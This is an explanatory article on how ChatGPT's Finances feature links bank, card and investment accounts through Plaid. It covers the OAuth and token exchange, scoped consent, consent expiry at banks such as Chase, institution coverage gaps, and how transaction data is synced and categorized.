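# How ChatGPT reads bank and investment accounts through Plaid

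## What Finances in ChatGPT is and who handles the data

Finances is a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that links a person's bank, card, loan and investment accounts, shows them on a dashboard and answers questions using their data. OpenAI released it as a preview on May 15, 2026. It is now open to users in the United States on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, on the web and in the iPhone and Android apps. OpenAI gets the data through Plaid, a company that transfers account data from financial institutions to apps. ChatGPT can read this data but cannot move money.

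### What a user sees

A user who opens Finances from the ChatGPT sidebar sees a page of widgets. OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, lists widgets for monthly spending by category, subscriptions and their next charge dates, upcoming bills, net worth over time, the mix of assets in a portfolio and the day's change in any shares the user owns. A widget appears only when ChatGPT has enough data to fill it, so someone who links only a checking account sees fewer widgets than someone who also links a brokerage account. The Finances page also shows the time of the last sync and flags accounts that need attention.

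ChatGPT can also draw on the linked accounts in an ordinary conversation. The user can type "@finances" or just ask a question, such as which subscriptions they are paying for or whether they are on pace to stay within their grocery budget. ChatGPT may cite the records it used. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a registered investment adviser or tax preparer, nor is it a fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to act in the client's interest.

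OpenAI's launch announcement, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), includes a demonstration in which ChatGPT twice answers a request for help saving a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, it gives generic advice about takeout, unused subscriptions and automatic transfers. With them, it lists a sample user's spending from February 1 to May 9, including about $1,620 on dining and drinks, and offers a plan to save about $705 a month. The second answer is far more specific, but it overstates the savings from dining. Even if all the dining money was spent in the three full months from February to April, the average is $540 a month, so the proposed $450 cap would save at most $90. The plan lists $200, an error a reader can catch only because the answer includes the totals.

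Users can also give ChatGPT financial information directly. If they mention a car they are saving for, a loan from their parents or a house that no linked account covers, ChatGPT can save the fact as a financial memory for later conversations about money. Tax Checkup, a tool on the Finances page, estimates a user's 2026 income tax from typed answers or uploaded documents such as pay stubs, and it doesn't require a linked account.

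### Four parties and what each one holds

Linking an account involves the user, the financial institution, Plaid and OpenAI. The user holds the login and chooses which accounts to link. The institution, which may be a bank, card issuer, lender or brokerage, keeps the original records and partly determines what data is shared. OpenAI notes that some institutions share balances but not full transaction histories, investment holdings or loan terms.

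Plaid maintains the connection and keeps data associated with it. OpenAI stores its own copy of the user's synced balances, transactions, investments and liabilities. Because both companies hold data, OpenAI promises that both will delete it when a user disconnects. ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers, according to OpenAI. OpenAI also has the user's conversations and financial memories, which can contain the same facts.

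When a user spends $60 on groceries, for example, the bank records the purchase, Plaid passes it to OpenAI, OpenAI stores it, and ChatGPT counts it under groceries. If the user asks about the food budget and ChatGPT mentions the purchase in its reply, the chat history also contains the purchase, and the user has to delete that conversation separately.

### Why apps use a data aggregator

Plaid is a data aggregator that collects account data from many institutions, with the customer's permission, and passes it to apps. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews personal finance features in ChatGPT Pro* (2026) describes it as a service that helps connect applications to financial institutions' systems.

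The main reason to use an aggregator is that it reduces the number of links that have to be built and maintained. According to OpenAI's help page, Plaid connects to more than 12,000 institutions and serves over 9,000 apps and services. If every app built its own link to every institution, there would be about 108 million links, and someone would have to repair each one whenever the institution changed its systems. With Plaid in the middle, each app and each institution needs only one link, or about 21,000 in total. The 108 million figure is an upper limit because few apps need every institution, though a chatbot for the general public needs more of them than most apps do.

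An aggregator can also clean up the data it passes on. Banks often describe a purchase in a cryptic string of letters and numbers. *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Plaid model, trained on de-identified data from across Plaid's network, that identifies the merchant and the context of the payment. Robinson, Plaid's chief technology officer, reports that the model classifies income 48% more accurately. This is Plaid's own figure, from a post promoting its product.

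ChatGPT is one of thousands of Plaid customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* lists the payment app Venmo and the brokerage Robinhood among the others. It also reports that the AI company Perplexity added Plaid links to consumer accounts on May 14, a day before OpenAI did. Many people who link an account to ChatGPT will therefore have used Plaid before, perhaps without noticing. Those earlier connections are separate, so disconnecting ChatGPT does not remove them.

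Plaid can reach an account in two ways. In the older one, the customer types a bank username and password into Plaid's screens, and Plaid uses them to get the data. In the other, which uses a standard called OAuth, the customer signs in and authorizes access at the bank, without giving Plaid the password. A password gives access to everything the customer can do online, including transfers, whereas a bank can limit an OAuth authorization to particular data and cancel it without a password change. Finances appears to use both methods. OpenAI's troubleshooting advice warns that Plaid may treat usernames and passwords as case-sensitive even where the bank does not, which would not matter if every user signed in at the bank.

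### From paid preview to free plans

OpenAI presented the launch as an answer to existing demand. It says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT for help with budgeting, investments, financial planning and similar topics. That figure counts people who ask about money, not people who have linked an account. The Next Web also wrote of 200 million monthly finance conversations, which is a different quantity. About a month before the launch, OpenAI bought Hiro Finance, a personal finance startup, chiefly for its team of roughly ten people, as The Next Web and the Miami Herald reported.

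Access then widened in steps, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record. Every step applied to the United States only.

| Date in 2026 | Plans | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| May 15 | Pro | Preview on the web and iOS, with accounts linked through Plaid |
| June 25 or 26 | Plus | Access for Plus users, and an Android version for Plus and Pro |
| September 21 | Plus and Pro | Credit reports and scores from Experian |
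| October 2 | Free and Go | Access on the web, iOS and Android |

Both June dates come from OpenAI. An update to the launch announcement is dated June 25, and the release note, dated June 26, describes a rollout still under way. Because such rollouts are gradual, individual Plus subscribers may have received the feature on other dates.

Reports also disagreed about the price of the preview. The Next Web listed Pro at $200 a month, while Zac Hall of the Apple news site 9to5Mac listed it at $100. A September release note lists Pro at both prices, so the two reports probably referred to different tiers. Based on the lower figure, linking a bank account to ChatGPT went from $100 a month to free in twenty weeks.

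OpenAI announced that last step on October 2, writing that Finances "is rolling out to Free and Go users in the U.S." The same notice appears in *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), the Croatian edition of the release notes on OpenAI's main site, under the label GA, the usual abbreviation for general availability. In May, OpenAI had said it was starting with a smaller group to learn from real use and aimed to make Finances available to everyone. It has now done so for personal plans in the United States.

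### Experian and Intuit

ChatGPT gets credit data through Experian rather than Plaid. Experian is a credit bureau, a company that compiles records of what people borrow and how they repay it. To connect a credit report, the user fills in Experian's form, and Experian checks the user's identity. OpenAI then receives the connection status and the credit data the user has authorized, including a VantageScore 3.0, a credit score that runs from 300 to 850. Users can connect a credit report, a bank, or both.

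A linked bank account and the Experian credit report can show different balances for the same debt. Experian updates its report and score monthly, and the report shows the balance the lender last reported, so a card payment may appear in the bank account well before it appears in the report. It is unclear who can use the credit feature. OpenAI's September notice limited it to Plus and Pro, and the October notice for Free and Go mentions only financial accounts. The current help page does not tie the feature to a particular plan.

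Intuit, the company behind the tax program TurboTax and the credit service Credit Karma, was also supposed to be part of Finances. In May, OpenAI told users that they would link accounts through Plaid, "with Intuit support coming soon." It said users might later be able to get a credit card recommendation, check their odds of approval and apply, or ask about the tax on a stock sale and book a session with a tax expert, all inside ChatGPT.

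By December 2026, that support had not appeared in OpenAI's public documentation. The help page lists Plaid and Experian as the connections for Finances and does not mention Intuit. The release notes from May 15 to October 30 mention neither an Intuit connection nor the cancellation of one. OpenAI has meanwhile added some of the same features, with credit scores from Experian and tax estimates from Tax Checkup. It is unclear whether these replace the Intuit plan or merely came first.

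OpenAI and Intuit are still working together. OpenAI announced their partnership in November 2025. Under the agreement, worth more than $100 million, Intuit would make deeper use of OpenAI's models. On December 3, 2026, OpenAI published an account of NightFalcon, a tool it built with Intuit to find security flaws.

Intuit also offers TurboTax, Credit Karma and two business products, QuickBooks and Mailchimp, as separate apps in ChatGPT. Intuit's *How do I access TurboTax tools in ChatGPT?* (2026), a help page updated on April 6, describes a TurboTax connection that was working more than a month before Finances existed. Intuit says that customers' data stay within its apps and are not used to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Those terms do not cover the bank data that a user links through Plaid.

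## How an account is linked, step by step

Suppose a ChatGPT user named Ruth has a checking account and a credit card at Chase, both under one login. She wants ChatGPT to be able to read the checking account but not the card. While she links the account, OpenAI, Plaid and Chase exchange several codes and tokens that she never sees, which determine who can read her data afterwards.

OpenAI's instructions describe the screens users see, and Plaid's documentation describes the exchanges behind them for apps in general. According to a Plaid representative cited in American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, the OpenAI integration works the same way as Plaid's integrations with all other companies, so ChatGPT probably uses Plaid's standard process. But Plaid leaves many settings to each app, and OpenAI has not confirmed which ones it chose.

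According to Plaid's *OAuth guide*, an app must answer a security questionnaire before its users can link Chase accounts. The app also supplies beforehand the description that customers see when a bank asks them to approve the connection.

### From "Get started" to the first sync

Ruth opens Finances, selects "Get started" and then "Connect with Plaid." OpenAI's servers request a link token from Plaid, a temporary code that opens Plaid's screens. The request includes OpenAI's client ID and secret, which work like a username and password for the company's Plaid account. Plaid's *Link endpoints* lists what else an app sends, including the name Plaid should show the user, a user ID, the country and the types of data requested. Plaid tells developers not to use an email address or phone number as the user ID.

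Ruth's browser receives the link token and uses it to open Plaid Link, the screens where she picks an institution, signs in and agrees to share data. Link offers to remember her phone number so she can connect faster next time. She selects "Continue as guest," an option described in Plaid's *How can I use my phone number to connect my account*, and picks Chase.

Before Ruth goes to Chase's site, Link lists the types of data OpenAI is requesting and the recommended permissions, in the bank's wording. Chase's website then opens in a new window. If she were using a phone with the Chase app installed, the app would open instead, and she could sign in with her face or fingerprint. Chase and Chime are the only U.S. banks that currently support this app sign-in through Plaid.

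Ruth signs in, selects the checking account, leaves out the card and authorizes the connection. (At some banks, customers choose the accounts in Link after they return.) Chase must now let Plaid in without giving it her password. Plaid's *Implementing the OAuth flow*, a guide for banks, describes how this usually works:

1. The bank sends the customer's browser back to Plaid with a one-time code. Plaid advises banks to let the code expire after ten minutes.
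2. Plaid's servers send the code directly to the bank's servers, along with an ID and secret that the bank issued to Plaid.
3. The bank returns two tokens of its own. Plaid uses one to read the data, and it typically lasts 15 minutes. Plaid uses the other to get a fresh reading token when the old one runs out, and recommends that banks keep it valid for at least 13 months.

These figures apply to banks that build to Plaid's specification, so Chase's may differ.

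Back in Link, Ruth sees that the account is connected. Link gives the ChatGPT page in her browser a public token, which the page forwards to OpenAI's servers. The servers exchange it with Plaid for an access token, a secret string that OpenAI sends with each request for her data. Plaid's *Link overview* describes the same sequence for most of Plaid's products.

The access token works for one Item, which Plaid's *Glossary* defines as one login at one institution. If Ruth had shared the card too, the same Item and token would have covered both accounts. If she later links a brokerage, OpenAI will get a second token for a second Item.

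When Ruth returns to ChatGPT, the first sync begins. OpenAI says it usually takes a few minutes but can take several hours in rare cases. ChatGPT may then summarize her recent activity and suggest questions to ask.

The process can also end early. If Ruth refuses access at Chase, Link closes without producing a public token, so OpenAI has nothing to exchange. Plaid's *Handling an invalid Link token* says a link token stops working if the user takes too long or makes too many failed sign-in attempts. The app then has to request another one.

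### Why there are three tokens

Linking takes several stages because some of them run in Ruth's browser, which OpenAI does not control. Browser extensions and malware may be able to read what passes through it, and anyone who copied OpenAI's Plaid secret could pose as OpenAI. OpenAI therefore keeps the secret on its own servers and gives the browser a link token, which opens Link with OpenAI's settings.

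When Ruth's login succeeds, Link returns a short-lived public token through her browser as confirmation. Only OpenAI can exchange it for the access token. This keeps the access token, which has no expiry date, out of her browser.

| Token | Where it goes | Lifetime | What a thief could do with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link token | From Plaid to OpenAI's servers, then to the user's device | 4 hours, or 30 minutes for a reconnection | Open Plaid's screens under the app's name, but see no bank data without getting through the login checks |
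| Public token | From Link on the user's device to OpenAI's servers | 30 minutes | Nothing, because the exchange requires OpenAI's client ID and secret |
| Access token | From Plaid to OpenAI's servers | No expiry | Nothing, because each request for data requires the same ID and secret |

Plaid's *Items*, the technical reference for managing Items, lists the ID and secret as required for both the exchange and later requests. A thief would therefore need both Ruth's access token and OpenAI's Plaid secret to read her transactions. If a break-in at OpenAI exposed the secret and many users' tokens, the thief could request whatever those users had agreed to share.

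OpenAI could respond by replacing the secret or its access tokens. When an app replaces an access token, Plaid cancels the old one immediately. In the standard process, OpenAI never receives Ruth's Chase password or the tokens Chase issued to Plaid, so the thief would not find them.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well OpenAI protects the data it holds. American Banker asked the company how it stores and secures users' financial data, but OpenAI did not respond before publication.

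### Who sees the password

Chase uses OAuth, so Ruth enters her password on Chase's pages, and neither Plaid nor OpenAI receives it. If Chase texts her a code as a second check, she enters that on Chase's pages too.

At a bank without OAuth, Ruth would type her username and password into Link, along with any one-time code from the bank. Plaid and the bank would both see the password. OpenAI would still get only a public token at the end, assuming it follows the standard process.

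If Ruth typed her bank password into Link and later changes it, the connection can stop working until she enters the new one. Plaid's *Updating Items via Link* gives this as an example of why users have to reconnect. Plaid says OAuth connections generally last longer and produce fewer errors.

Users cannot pick the method. Many of the largest U.S. banks require OAuth, smaller ones are less likely to offer it, and a bank that is switching methods may have some customers on each. Ruth can tell which one applies before she types anything, because with OAuth the bank's own site or app opens, and otherwise a password field appears in Link itself. If she does not want to give Plaid her password, she can stop there and describe the account to ChatGPT instead.

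People who have used Plaid before may not need their bank password. If Ruth had given Plaid her phone number while connecting another app, Plaid could recognize the number, text her a code and offer the accounts she had already connected. According to Plaid's *The returning user experience*, Link may reuse the existing connection and take the user straight to choosing accounts. Otherwise, the user has to sign in again.

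Plaid presents this shortcut to banks as a way to reduce logins, since customers can add a new app without repeating the bank's full OAuth process. It also shifts part of the security check from the bank to Plaid, which checks the phone number and the device, so control of the phone becomes more important. The shortcut could affect many ChatGPT users, because more than 100 million people have a saved profile with Plaid. Whether it works for a Chase account depends partly on how Chase issues its tokens.

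### Sharing one account and withholding another

Ruth's decision to leave out her credit card is an example of what Plaid calls scoped consent. With OAuth, a bank can let customers share one account and withhold another under the same login. It may also let them withhold a type of data, such as transaction history, while sharing their name and address.

As Robinson writes, consumers decide what to share when they connect through Plaid, but the app decides which refusals will stop the connection. Plaid sells apps access to data as separate products, such as Transactions, Investments and Liabilities (cards and loans). When an app requests a link token, it can list each product in one of four ways.

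| How the app lists the product | If the bank does not support it | If the user withholds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The user cannot connect that bank | Link shows an error and asks the user to start again |
| Required if supported | The account connects without it | Link shows an error and asks the user to start again |
| Optional | The account connects without it | The account connects without it |
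| Consent for later use | The account connects | The account connects, but the app cannot get the data |

Link also shows the error if the user shares no accounts at all. If the connection succeeds but some permissions are missing, Plaid returns an error for any later request for the withheld data.

OpenAI has not published which products it requires. On its help page, it says an institution may be missing because it does not support the data Finances needs, which suggests that at least one product is required. But some accounts connect without all the data Finances can use, so OpenAI probably does not require every product.

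Ruth may still have to share her transactions to link her account. If OpenAI lists them as "required if supported," a bank that cannot supply transactions can connect without them, but Link will reject Ruth's attempt if she withholds hers, because Chase can supply them.

Leaving out the card is more likely to work. The user must share at least one suitable account for each required product, so a checking account alone would not be enough if OpenAI required Liabilities. But OpenAI probably does not require a card or loan, because it tells users that they choose which accounts to connect, and its dashboard adapts to the available data.

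Ruth has a particular reason to choose carefully the first time. At most institutions, an app can let users remove an account by going back through Link, but Chase customers have to use the Security Center on Chase's site. And if Ruth shared the card, deleted the connection in ChatGPT and then linked Chase again with the same login, Chase would still apply her old permissions.

### Plaid's consent notices

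Ruth agrees to share her data twice, once at Chase and once in Link. The notice in Link is part of what Plaid calls Data Transparency Messaging. It appears above the "Continue" button, either on the screen before the bank's site opens or, for banks without OAuth, on the screen where users select accounts. Plaid's *Data Transparency Messaging Guide* says Plaid introduced the messaging to help apps comply with the federal rule on consumers' financial data.

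The notice lists the types of data the app is requesting. To see why, the user has to select "Learn more," which opens a panel with up to three purposes. OpenAI selects these from Plaid's list, which includes "Track and manage your finances," "Prepare your taxes" and "Pay down debt," but it has not confirmed which ones it selected.

The stated purposes are a weaker safeguard than they may appear. A Plaid spokesperson told American Banker that the company shares data only for "specific, approved purposes," but according to the guide, developers can select any purposes, up to the limit of three. An app can list a payment purpose even if it has no access to Plaid's payment products.

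Plaid enforces the limits on data types more strictly. Once these notices are on, it returns data only for products the user has agreed to share. To get another type later, OpenAI would have to send Ruth back through Link, unless her first agreement already covered it.

That first agreement may be broader than Ruth expects. OpenAI says ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and liabilities. For the last three, the matching Plaid products also require consent to share "contact info," which may include the account owner's name, email, phone number and address. If, as seems likely, OpenAI uses those products, Ruth will see contact information in the notice even though OpenAI's list omits it. Her consent would allow OpenAI to request those details, though it might not do so.

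Bank account and routing numbers are a separate type of data that none of those products requires. If the notice doesn't list them, that would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers.

Not every Plaid customer uses these notices yet. Plaid has automatically enrolled new customers in the United States and Canada since October 31, 2024, but it has not set a date for enrolling all its older customers. OpenAI launched Finances well after automatic enrollment began, so OpenAI is probably enrolled, but this is unconfirmed. Without the notices, an app that Plaid has approved for a product can generally request that product for any connected login without asking the user again.

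Where the notices are in use, Plaid records which products, data types and purposes the user agreed to. Apps can look up this history for at least three years.

### Reconnecting an account

A working connection can later fail. Finances shows "action required" when the bank needs the customer to do something, such as enter a security code, accept new terms, reset a password or turn on sharing with outside companies. OpenAI advises users to sign in directly at the bank, complete whatever it asks for and try again in ChatGPT. Until the connection works again, Finances may keep showing data from the last successful sync, so a balance on the dashboard can be out of date.

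Plaid repairs connections through update mode, a version of Link for existing Items. OpenAI's servers request a new link token and include the Item's access token in the request to identify the connection to repair. For most institutions, Plaid asks the user only for what is missing. For example, if a one-time code has expired, Ruth may just need to enter a new one.

Her access token stays the same, so OpenAI does not have to repeat the exchange. Plaid's next update includes what it missed since it last reached the bank. If the connection was down for more than 24 hours, Plaid checks for new transactions as soon as she finishes reconnecting.

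Some connections recover without any action in ChatGPT. If Ruth has linked the same account to another app through Plaid, repairing the connection there may also fix it in ChatGPT. Some banks require customers to renew their consent periodically, so an account can need attention even when nothing has gone wrong.

Apps can also use update mode to ask for another account or type of data. This would help if Ruth decides to share her credit card after all, because creating a new connection with the same Chase login but a different set of accounts stops the old connection from working. OpenAI has not confirmed whether Finances lets users add an account this way.

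OpenAI tells users whose username has changed to remove the existing connection and link the account again. Under Plaid's standard process, relinking creates a new Item with its own access token.

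## What support for 12,000 institutions means in practice

OpenAI launched Finances "with support for more than 12,000 financial institutions," but that is the number of institutions in Plaid's whole network. Some of them do not work with Finances, and others supply only part of the data it uses. Even the large banks differ in what they share and for how long.

### What the number counts

Of the 12,000 institutions Plaid supports, over 10,000 are in the United States and Canada, according to Plaid's *US and Canada Bank Coverage Explorer*, a search tool on its website. Most of the other 2,000 or so are probably in Europe, where Plaid also operates, and would be of little use to a feature that is open only in the United States. According to Plaid's *Introduction to Investments*, investment data is available from over 3,200 institutions in the United States and Canada, roughly a third of the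 total there. That fraction understates Plaid's coverage, because many small banks and credit unions have no investment accounts to share.

The one outside count, Open Banking Tracker's *Plaid supported banks list*, was a little lower, at 9,706 institutions in August 2026. It included some institutions in Europe and came with a warning that actual coverage may be higher.

Anyone can use Plaid's search tool to look up a bank and see which types of data it supports, though Plaid does not update the results in real time. OpenAI has not published which types of data Finances requires, so a listing does not guarantee that the bank will work with Finances.

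### Missing banks and missing data

OpenAI gives three reasons why a user may not find an institution:

- Plaid does not support it yet.
- Plaid supports it, but the institution does not support the data Finances needs.
- Plaid used to support it but cannot connect to it reliably at the moment.

It also suggests searching for the institution under another name.

A bank that worked last month can disappear from the list of supported institutions. NerdWallet's *Trouble linking your bank account*, a help page for another app that uses Plaid, attributes connection failures to server problems, system upgrades, security changes or a bank's decision to limit data sharing. If Plaid cannot maintain a reliable connection, it may remove the bank temporarily or, in some cases, permanently.

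Partial data is harder to notice because the account appears to have connected normally. OpenAI notes that a connected account may lack transactions, holdings or loan details such as interest rates. ChatGPT cannot break down spending without transactions, and if interest rates are missing, it cannot work out which of two debts costs more unless the user supplies them.

An institution may also provide only a short history. For investment accounts, Plaid itself limits transaction history to 24 months, so a share purchase from three years ago will not appear as a transaction even if the brokerage still has the record.

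Plaid filled some of these gaps during 2026. It reported better coverage of mortgages in June and of credit card interest rates in July, and in October it added transactions for auto loans and lines of credit. It did not say how many institutions still lack each type of data. In June it also began supplying tax lots, which record when an investor bought each batch of shares and at what price. These records help estimate the tax on a sale. Plaid started with Robinhood, E*TRADE, Wealthfront and Interactive Brokers, and said more institutions would follow.

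Users can fill a gap with a financial memory, but it doesn't update from a bank connection. If a user enters a loan balance in October and makes a payment in November, the saved balance will be too high until they correct it.

### Chase, Capital One, Schwab and Fidelity

In the TechCrunch article *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for personal finance, will let you connect bank accounts*, Mehta (2026) listed six large institutions that users could connect: Schwab, Fidelity, Chase, Robinhood, American Express and Capital One. Quartz (2026) listed the same six. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Robinson's post for Plaid mentions a particular bank in its text. Plaid's documentation does confirm that apps can connect to the four institutions compared here.

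All four use OAuth. The table shows how they differ, according to Plaid.

| Institution | Sign-in | Consent renewal | Known gaps and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | OAuth, on Chase's site or in its mobile app | Customer chooses 6 months, 1 year or, in some apps, "always" | A new link with a different set of accounts stops the old one |
| Capital One | OAuth | Every year | No pending transactions, some descriptions redacted, no linking of past-due cards |
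| Schwab | OAuth | Every year | One active connection per customer in each app |
| Fidelity | OAuth | Every year | None listed |

Plaid wrote this list for developers and included only the differences most likely to affect their apps, so Fidelity's blank entry is weak evidence that its data is complete.

Capital One has the most gaps. ChatGPT may not see pending transactions, which are purchases the bank has approved but not yet finalized. If a Capital One customer spends $80 on groceries on Saturday and asks ChatGPT about the food budget on Sunday, the answer may leave out the $80. Capital One also redacts some transaction descriptions, and Plaid warns that this can make its spending categories less accurate.

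The rule on past-due cards affects people who may especially want help with debt. Someone who has missed a Capital One payment cannot link that card but can still type in its balance and interest rate.

Since May 18, 2026, three days after Finances launched, however, Plaid has been able to get Capital One card balances in real time for new and reconnected links, according to Releasebot's *Plaid Release Notes*, a copy of Plaid's announcements. Plaid can therefore supply a current card balance without the pending purchases.

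If a Schwab customer links the same login to ChatGPT a second time, the new connection replaces the first, even if they choose the same accounts. Schwab and Fidelity also take longer than most institutions to approve a new app. Until September 2026, Plaid told developers to allow up to six weeks for Schwab and eight for Fidelity. It has since cut the wait to five business days for Schwab and about four weeks for Fidelity. The approval is for the app, so ChatGPT users do not wait for it each time they link an account.

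Plaid has also changed its instructions for removing a single Chase account. In June, it told developers that customers had to do this in Chase's Security Center. According to its current guide, the Security Center can only cut off an app entirely, so a customer who wants to stop sharing one account must go back through Link and deselect it on Chase's screens. If Ruth had shared her credit card by mistake, she would now need a way to reopen Link from ChatGPT, and OpenAI has not confirmed that Finances offers one for this purpose.

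### When consent runs out

Ruth's authorization at Chase may have an end date. Since August 2026, Chase has asked customers who link an account to choose how long the app can have access. There is no default, so they must pick an option to finish.

The "always" option is available only if the app is enabled for Auth, the Plaid product that supplies account and routing numbers. OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers, so OpenAI may have had no reason to enable Auth. If it didn't, Ruth can choose only six months or a year, and ChatGPT would have to renew its access more often than an app that uses Auth, even though it asks for less sensitive data.

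Chase introduced the choice gradually. *Chase Consent Duration Changes*, a notice from the finance app Empower, gives a schedule that began with 1% of personal accounts on August 21 and reached 100% in the week of September 29. Customers with only a Chase card followed in October. OpenAI opened Finances to free users on October 2, so most free users who link a Chase checking account will have seen the new screen.

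Connections made before the change default to "always," but customers can choose a shorter period in the Security Center. Plaid expects the first Chase consents to expire in February 2027. A free user who linked Chase on October 2 and chose six months would have to renew in early April.

American Express, Bank of America, Capital One, Citibank, Fidelity, Navy Federal, PNC, Schwab and TD Bank require users to renew their consent every year. USAA requires renewal every 18 months, and Brex and Revolut every three months. Finances launched in May 2026, so the first yearly consents should expire in May 2027. Most users have not yet had to renew, so it is too early to know how smoothly OpenAI handles renewals.

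According to Plaid's documentation, Plaid automatically notifies the app a week before consent expires. The app can then ask the user to reauthorize access through Link. If the user does not renew in time, Plaid marks the connection as needing a new login and the data stops arriving. Since August, Plaid has marked the connection as soon as consent expires, even if it is not trying to fetch data at that moment.

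OpenAI has not said whether it passes on the one-week warning. If it does not, Ruth's first sign of trouble may be an "action required" notice on the Finances page. OpenAI does not list expired consent among its examples of what can trigger that notice, so she could waste time checking a password that still works. Signing in at Chase, as OpenAI advises, will confirm that her login works, but she must also go back through Link to renew an expired connection.

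Rules for renewing consent can depend on which aggregator an app uses. Plaid describes its bank-specific rules as standard for any company that uses the same bank connection. But *Open Banking Sources*, a guide from the competing aggregator Morningstar, lists a yearly limit for Capital One and none for Schwab, where each successful data collection extends consent. A Schwab customer may therefore have to renew in ChatGPT but not in an app that gets its data through Morningstar.

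### Bank of America's 2026 migration

A connection can also break when the bank replaces the system behind it. During 2026, Bank of America moved Plaid connections to a new API, the interface its computers use to send data to other companies. Plaid set up new links on the new API from February to mid-March, then began disconnecting existing links from the old API in stages.

Suppose a customer had linked Bank of America to a budgeting app in 2025. When that connection was due to move to the new API, Plaid notified the app, which then had one week to get the customer to go back through Link and complete the move. If the customer didn't, the connection stopped working, even though the customer's password was correct and the bank was operating normally. The customer could still repair it later by going back through Link.

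Plaid ended its migration of Bank of America connections on October 15. Any connection that wasn't migrated now needs a new login. For migrated connections, consent lasts up to 12 months, and customers use the bank's own screen to choose which accounts to share.

Most ChatGPT users probably avoided this disruption. Finances launched about two months after Plaid was due to finish switching new links to the new API, so a Bank of America account first linked through ChatGPT should have used that API from the start. The same customers may still have had to reconnect older apps, and might have wondered why one app had lost their account while another still showed it.

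Only some banks force people to reconnect by a deadline. Capital One also has a newer connection, but its older links move to it only when the user next reconnects. When a bank first adopts OAuth, Plaid may interrupt existing links, normally over a 90-day period.

The change at Bank of America caused problems for the budgeting app Quicken Simplifi. On February 27, Coach Natalie (2026) reported in *Bank of America*, an alert on the app's support forum, that pending transactions had stopped downloading after the app moved to the bank's new API. Simplifi expected a fix early the next week but did not mark the problem as resolved until March 12.

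On May 12, Coach Natalie posted another alert. Some Simplifi users who tried to repair their Bank of America connection were stuck in a loop because the app was trying to reconnect to a version the bank had already replaced. The workaround was to convert the accounts to manual ones and add them again through the new connection. Simplifi later marked this problem as resolved too.

These alerts show that a change at a bank can remove data or stop an app's repair button from working. They are not evidence of a fault in ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether Simplifi's connection used Plaid.

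### How often connections fail

No one appears to have independently measured how often ChatGPT's bank connections fail or how much data they miss. The closest evidence is TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature*, in which a reporter describes the setup as no harder than that of any other ChatGPT plug-in. This is one person's experience of linking accounts, so it cannot show how well connections last.

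OpenAI's troubleshooting advice covers the common causes of failed connections, but OpenAI doesn't say how often each occurs. The login details may be wrong, the account may be locked, the bank may be down, or the bank may want the customer to complete a security step. If the bank is down, OpenAI tells users to try again later. If the bank rejects a username or password, OpenAI recommends typing the details without autofill or a password manager. Plaid's Android login screen did have a bug with password managers, which Plaid fixed in October.

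Plaid provides more detail on a status page where people can look up known problems at a particular bank, although NerdWallet notes that they need a free Plaid account. Since June 2026, Plaid has also shown each app how well its own connections are working and how many of them each problem affects. OpenAI can probably see these figures for Finances but has not published them.

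## What data ChatGPT receives and how it turns them into answers

Once an account is linked, OpenAI receives up to four kinds of data through Plaid: balances, transactions, investments and liabilities. ChatGPT combines this data with what the user has told it. Its answers can be wrong even when the bank's records are correct, because a purchase can be missing, miscategorized or counted twice.

### The four kinds of data

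The examples below come from OpenAI's description of Finances and from Plaid's *Transactions*, a technical reference for developers. Some institutions leave fields out.

| Kind of data | Example fields | A question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | Current balance, available balance, credit limit | How much cash should I keep in checking? |
| Transactions | Date, amount, merchant, location, category | Where did I spend the most this month? |
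| Investments | Holdings, size of each position, current value | How is my portfolio allocated? |
| Liabilities | Interest rate, payment due date, other loan details | How should I pay down my card debt? |

An account can have two balances. If Ruth has $2,000 in checking and an $80 grocery purchase is pending, her current balance is $2,000 but her available balance is typically $1,920. The available balance better reflects what she can spend, but not every bank calculates it.

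On a credit card, a positive current balance is a debt. Someone who owes $900 on a card with a $5,000 limit has an available balance of about $4,100, which is the amount they can still borrow. To work out net worth, ChatGPT has to subtract the $900 and ignore the $4,100.

Plaid's account records also include each account's name and the last two to four characters of its number, which help tell two checking accounts apart.

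### How the data is synced

In Plaid's standard process, OpenAI's servers send Plaid the access token for Ruth's login and a bookmark for the last update they received. Plaid replies with the transactions it has added, changed or removed since then. The first request has no bookmark, so Plaid sends all the history it has collected.

Plaid collects that history in two rounds. If only the first round is done when Ruth asks about her spending, ChatGPT may answer from an incomplete history.

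Plaid requests 90 days of transactions by default, but an app can ask for up to 24 months. Plaid recommends at least 180 days for apps that use its tool for finding recurring payments. To extend the period later, the app must delete the connection and ask the user to link the account again.

OpenAI has not published the period of transaction history it chose. With 90 days of history, ChatGPT would receive three payments for a monthly streaming service but at most one for a yearly subscription, and one payment is weak evidence of a subscription. A user who asks about spending "this year" can check whether the history goes back far enough by asking for the date of the earliest transaction available to ChatGPT.

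New purchases also take time to arrive. Plaid typically checks a bank for new transactions one to four times a day, although Robinson describes ChatGPT's answers as "real-time." The balances Plaid sends with those transactions may also be stored copies. Plaid offers one request for a live balance and another for an immediate check for new transactions, but it is unclear whether OpenAI uses either. If Ruth buys lunch at noon and asks about her dining budget at one o'clock, ChatGPT's answer may not include the lunch.

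### How a purchase gets its category

Plaid gives each transaction a broad category, a detailed category and a confidence level. Plaid's *Personal Finance Category migration guide* gives the example of a purchase filed under general merchandise, then electronics, with "very high" confidence. In 2023, Plaid had about 16 broad categories and 104 detailed ones, according to its *Introducing a new categorization taxonomy and category list*. It added more in December 2025, mostly for income and loans. Plaid said the new version was up to 10% more accurate on broad categories and 20% on detailed ones, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Launches Predictive Transaction Categories to Support AI for Banks*.

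OpenAI says ChatGPT categorizes the data too, so the groups a user sees may not match Plaid's. For example, the sample answer in OpenAI's launch announcement has a group called "Groceries & household" and puts Target purchases under "Shopping."

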